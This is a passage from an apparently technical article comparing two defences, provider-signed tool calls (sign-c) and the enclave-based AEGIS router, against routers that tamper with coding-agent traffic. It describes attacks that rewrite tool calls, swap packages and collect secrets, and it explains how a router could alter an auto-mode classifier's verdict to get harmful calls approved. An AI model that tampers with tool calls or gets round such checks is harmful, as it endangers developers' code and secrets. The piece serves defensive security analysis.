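A small program on the developer's machine, called the sidecar, requests this statement at the start of each session. Before sending anything confidential, it checks that:

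1. the statement has a valid signature from the hardware platform and the enclave is not in debugging mode;
2. the measurement matches the one the developer has approved;
3. the statement includes a random number the sidecar has just generated, so it can't be a recording of an earlier session;
4. the statement identifies the certificate for the current connection, so the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.

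If any check fails, the sidecar sends neither the request nor the router credential. Checking before sending protects secrets in the request. Verification after a response arrives could stop an altered tool call, but the router would already have the prompt and source code.

#### Approving the code

A measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is harmless, so the operator publishes the source code and build instructions. The developer reviews the code, builds it and confirms that the result has the same measurement. A public log records each release, which makes it harder for the operator to give one customer a different version.

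The review is manageable because only 851 lines of code handle the traffic. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to look for them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean code. One of the faults Codex missed let the host change the model named in a request. Ten planted faults are too few to show how well an agent would find a carefully hidden one. The reviewing agent should also connect to its provider without going through the router under review.

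Developers who don't want to rebuild every release can accept any measurement signed by a key they trust. This would give little protection against an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October, in which the project's own release system signed the malicious version. A developer who approves each measurement individually would have been exposed only after accepting the new version.

#### Test results and overhead

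Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack on an ordinary router, and all four succeeded: rewriting a tool call, replacing a package, tampering only under chosen conditions, and collecting secrets. With AEGIS, the host could not read responses to rewrite them or requests to search them for secrets. They also captured the network traffic on the host during a live session and found only encrypted text.

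For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay code running outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay grows with the size of the request, reaching 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Coding agents resend a growing conversation on every turn, so the delay would increase somewhat over a long session. Even then, it is short compared with the roughly one second the tested providers took to answer short requests.

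The prototype successfully carried 100 requests each to OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini. The requests were synthetic, so the test doesn't show how a long session in a coding agent would behave. Its endpoints also did not include Anthropic's own API, which Claude Code normally uses.

Because OpenRouter is itself a router, AEGIS can confirm that a response arrived exactly as OpenRouter sent it, but not that OpenRouter or a service behind it left the model's output unaltered. Each further router in the chain would need its own attestation, which Xie and colleagues leave for future work.

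#### The hardware and its limits

The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its users have to trust Amazon's hardware and the key that signs its attestations. Researchers have broken enclave protections on other hardware, for example by observing side effects of the processor's work. Xie and colleagues exclude such attacks and physical tampering from their guarantees.

Users also have to trust the public authorities that issue website certificates. The enclave uses these certificates to confirm that it has reached the real provider, so a fraudulent one could cause it to accept the wrong server.

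The operator can still see some information, including the size and timing of each piece of a streamed response. Earlier research has reconstructed text from such patterns, and a router operator is well placed to collect them. AEGIS doesn't add padding to hide them. This matters to developers who want to keep their prompts private, although the patterns don't help anyone change a tool call.

### Comparing the two designs

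| | sign-c | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The provider signs responses, and the developer installs the shim | The operator moves part of the router into an enclave, and the developer installs the sidecar |
| What the developer has to trust | The provider's signing key, the shim and the source of the stored key | The hardware, the reviewed code, the certificate authorities and the provider |
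| What it protects in a response | Tool calls and the stop reason | Every byte |
| Can the router's operator read the traffic? | Yes, without the optional encryption | No, apart from sizes, timing, usage and similar details |
| Several routers in a chain | One signature can cover the whole chain | Each router needs attestation |
| Conversion between formats | Untested | Not supported |
| Added time | About 3 ms per call | About 6 ms per small request, plus 12 ms per session |

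A company that runs its own router could build something like AEGIS without a provider's help. This would help against a takeover like the one Obsidian Security demonstrated on LiteLLM. An administrator of the host would see only encrypted text, and altering the enclave's code would change its measurement.

Anonymous resellers have little reason to adopt AEGIS, and any that intend to tamper with tool calls have a strong reason to avoid it. Developers can still benefit from AEGIS by refusing to use routers without attestation, but they may have to give up the cheapest services. With sign-c, the router doesn't have to be honest or install anything. Once a provider signs its tool calls, a developer can detect altered calls even when using an untrusted reseller, as long as the reseller forwards the signature.

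The designs also differ in how they would protect auto mode. If the classifier's verdict travels as ordinary text, sign-c's signature doesn't cover it, so a router could still change it. The router could no longer insert its own call, but it could get approval for a harmful call the model itself had made. AEGIS covers all traffic between the developer's machine and the provider, including the verdict. The optional encryption in sign-c should also protect the verdict.

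#### What an origin check doesn't stop

Neither design stops prompt injection, because the model itself produced the call. Under sign-c, the provider would sign the call, and under AEGIS, the enclave would deliver it unchanged.

Both studies assume an honest provider. A compromised provider could generate harmful calls and either sign them or send them to the enclave as its normal response. If an attacker obtained only sign-c's private key, a router working with that attacker could also put valid signatures on altered calls until the provider replaced the key and developers received the new one.

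Developers would still need deny rules, a sandbox and some form of review for all these calls, and for the model's own mistakes. An origin check would narrow a classifier's job to judging calls that the model had actually proposed.

### What providers sign today

The table draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Thought signatures*, OpenAI's API reference, AWS's *Thinking encryption* and EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*. EigenLabs runs a small model service called EigenAI.

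| Provider | What the response carries | Who uses or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A signature field on reasoning blocks, but none on the sample tool call | Anthropic's API, when the agent sends the block back |
| Google (Gemini 3) | An encrypted "thought signature" on the first tool call in each step | Google's API, on the next request |
| OpenAI | Encrypted reasoning, if the developer asks for it | OpenAI's API, on later turns |
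| AWS, for Claude models | The same kind of signature on reasoning blocks | The API, when the agent sends the block back |
| EigenLabs | A signature over the network identifier, model, prompt and output | The client |

The first four let a provider continue a model's earlier reasoning without showing it to the user. Anthropic's signature field, for example, contains an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which its server decrypts on the next turn. The agent returns the field but cannot verify it. The provider's checks also happen too late to prevent harm, because the agent runs the tool call before it sends the next request.

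Google comes closest to signing a tool call, because it attaches a signature to the call itself. But Google describes the signature as an encrypted representation of the model's thinking, not as proof of the call's arguments. When a response contains several parallel calls, only the first carries a signature. Developers can also submit calls that Gemini never made, such as when they transfer a conversation from another model, so the API accepting a call doesn't prove where it came from.

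Anthropic recently made its own check stricter. The API now verifies that a reasoning block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 and, on several other models, to accounts created since August 31, 2026. It is meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train competing models.

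The new check could incidentally expose a router that changes an earlier message partway through a conversation. But Anthropic ties each reasoning block only to what came before it, so altering the tool call that follows would not conflict with that block. Any error message would also have to travel back through the router.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates tool-call signing as "currently deployable" because Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their responses. But Ansari specifies that these signatures let a provider recognize its own earlier output and don't let a third party verify where the output came from. The September review of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and AWS found that none of them issues a certificate that covers a complete response and that a client could check. It lists OpenAI's strict tool use as validation of a call's structure, and AWS's contribution as audit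 logs.

EigenLabs is an exception. Its customers can check a signature on every response themselves. The signature also covers the prompt, so it should reveal an altered request too. But it covers the output as a whole, so it may be more sensitive to a router's harmless reformatting than sign-c is.

### Adoption by December 2026

Some routers already use signatures or enclaves, but not in the way that sign-c and AEGIS propose. LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* describes a feature that signs tool calls on their way to MCP servers, which give models access to outside tools. The signature proves to the server that a call came through LiteLLM, but not that the model made it, so a compromised LiteLLM router could sign a call it had inserted.

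Xie and colleagues identify three existing gateways that offer attestation, from OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala. These gateways run larger programs that transform requests or responses inside the enclave, so attestation doesn't establish that they delivered the model's output unchanged. The client also verifies them only after sending its request. By one count, OpenGradient's gateway has 10,434 lines of code and AEGIS has 1,236, including the 851 lines of the relay itself.

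Standards work is at an early stage. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a way for recipients to determine which model produced a response and whether the provider had authorized the server that delivered it. The August document is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal that anyone can submit and that expires after six months unless its author renews it.

Other researchers want to verify a router's choices as well as its output. *VeriRouter* (October 2026) checks how a router selects a model and handles the data, without revealing the router's private information. It adds 4.08 seconds when the router selects a model on every turn, or 0.11 seconds when the selection stays fixed for a session. The first delay would be noticeable in a task with dozens of turns.

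By early December, there was no public sign that any provider or router operator had adopted sign-c or AEGIS. Luo and colleagues reported the problem to New API's maintainers and to agent makers, including Anthropic, and suggested a fix. They propose that providers put the signature in one extra response header and publish the verification key on their own websites. Software without a stored key would ignore the header, so a provider could start signing without disrupting existing agents.
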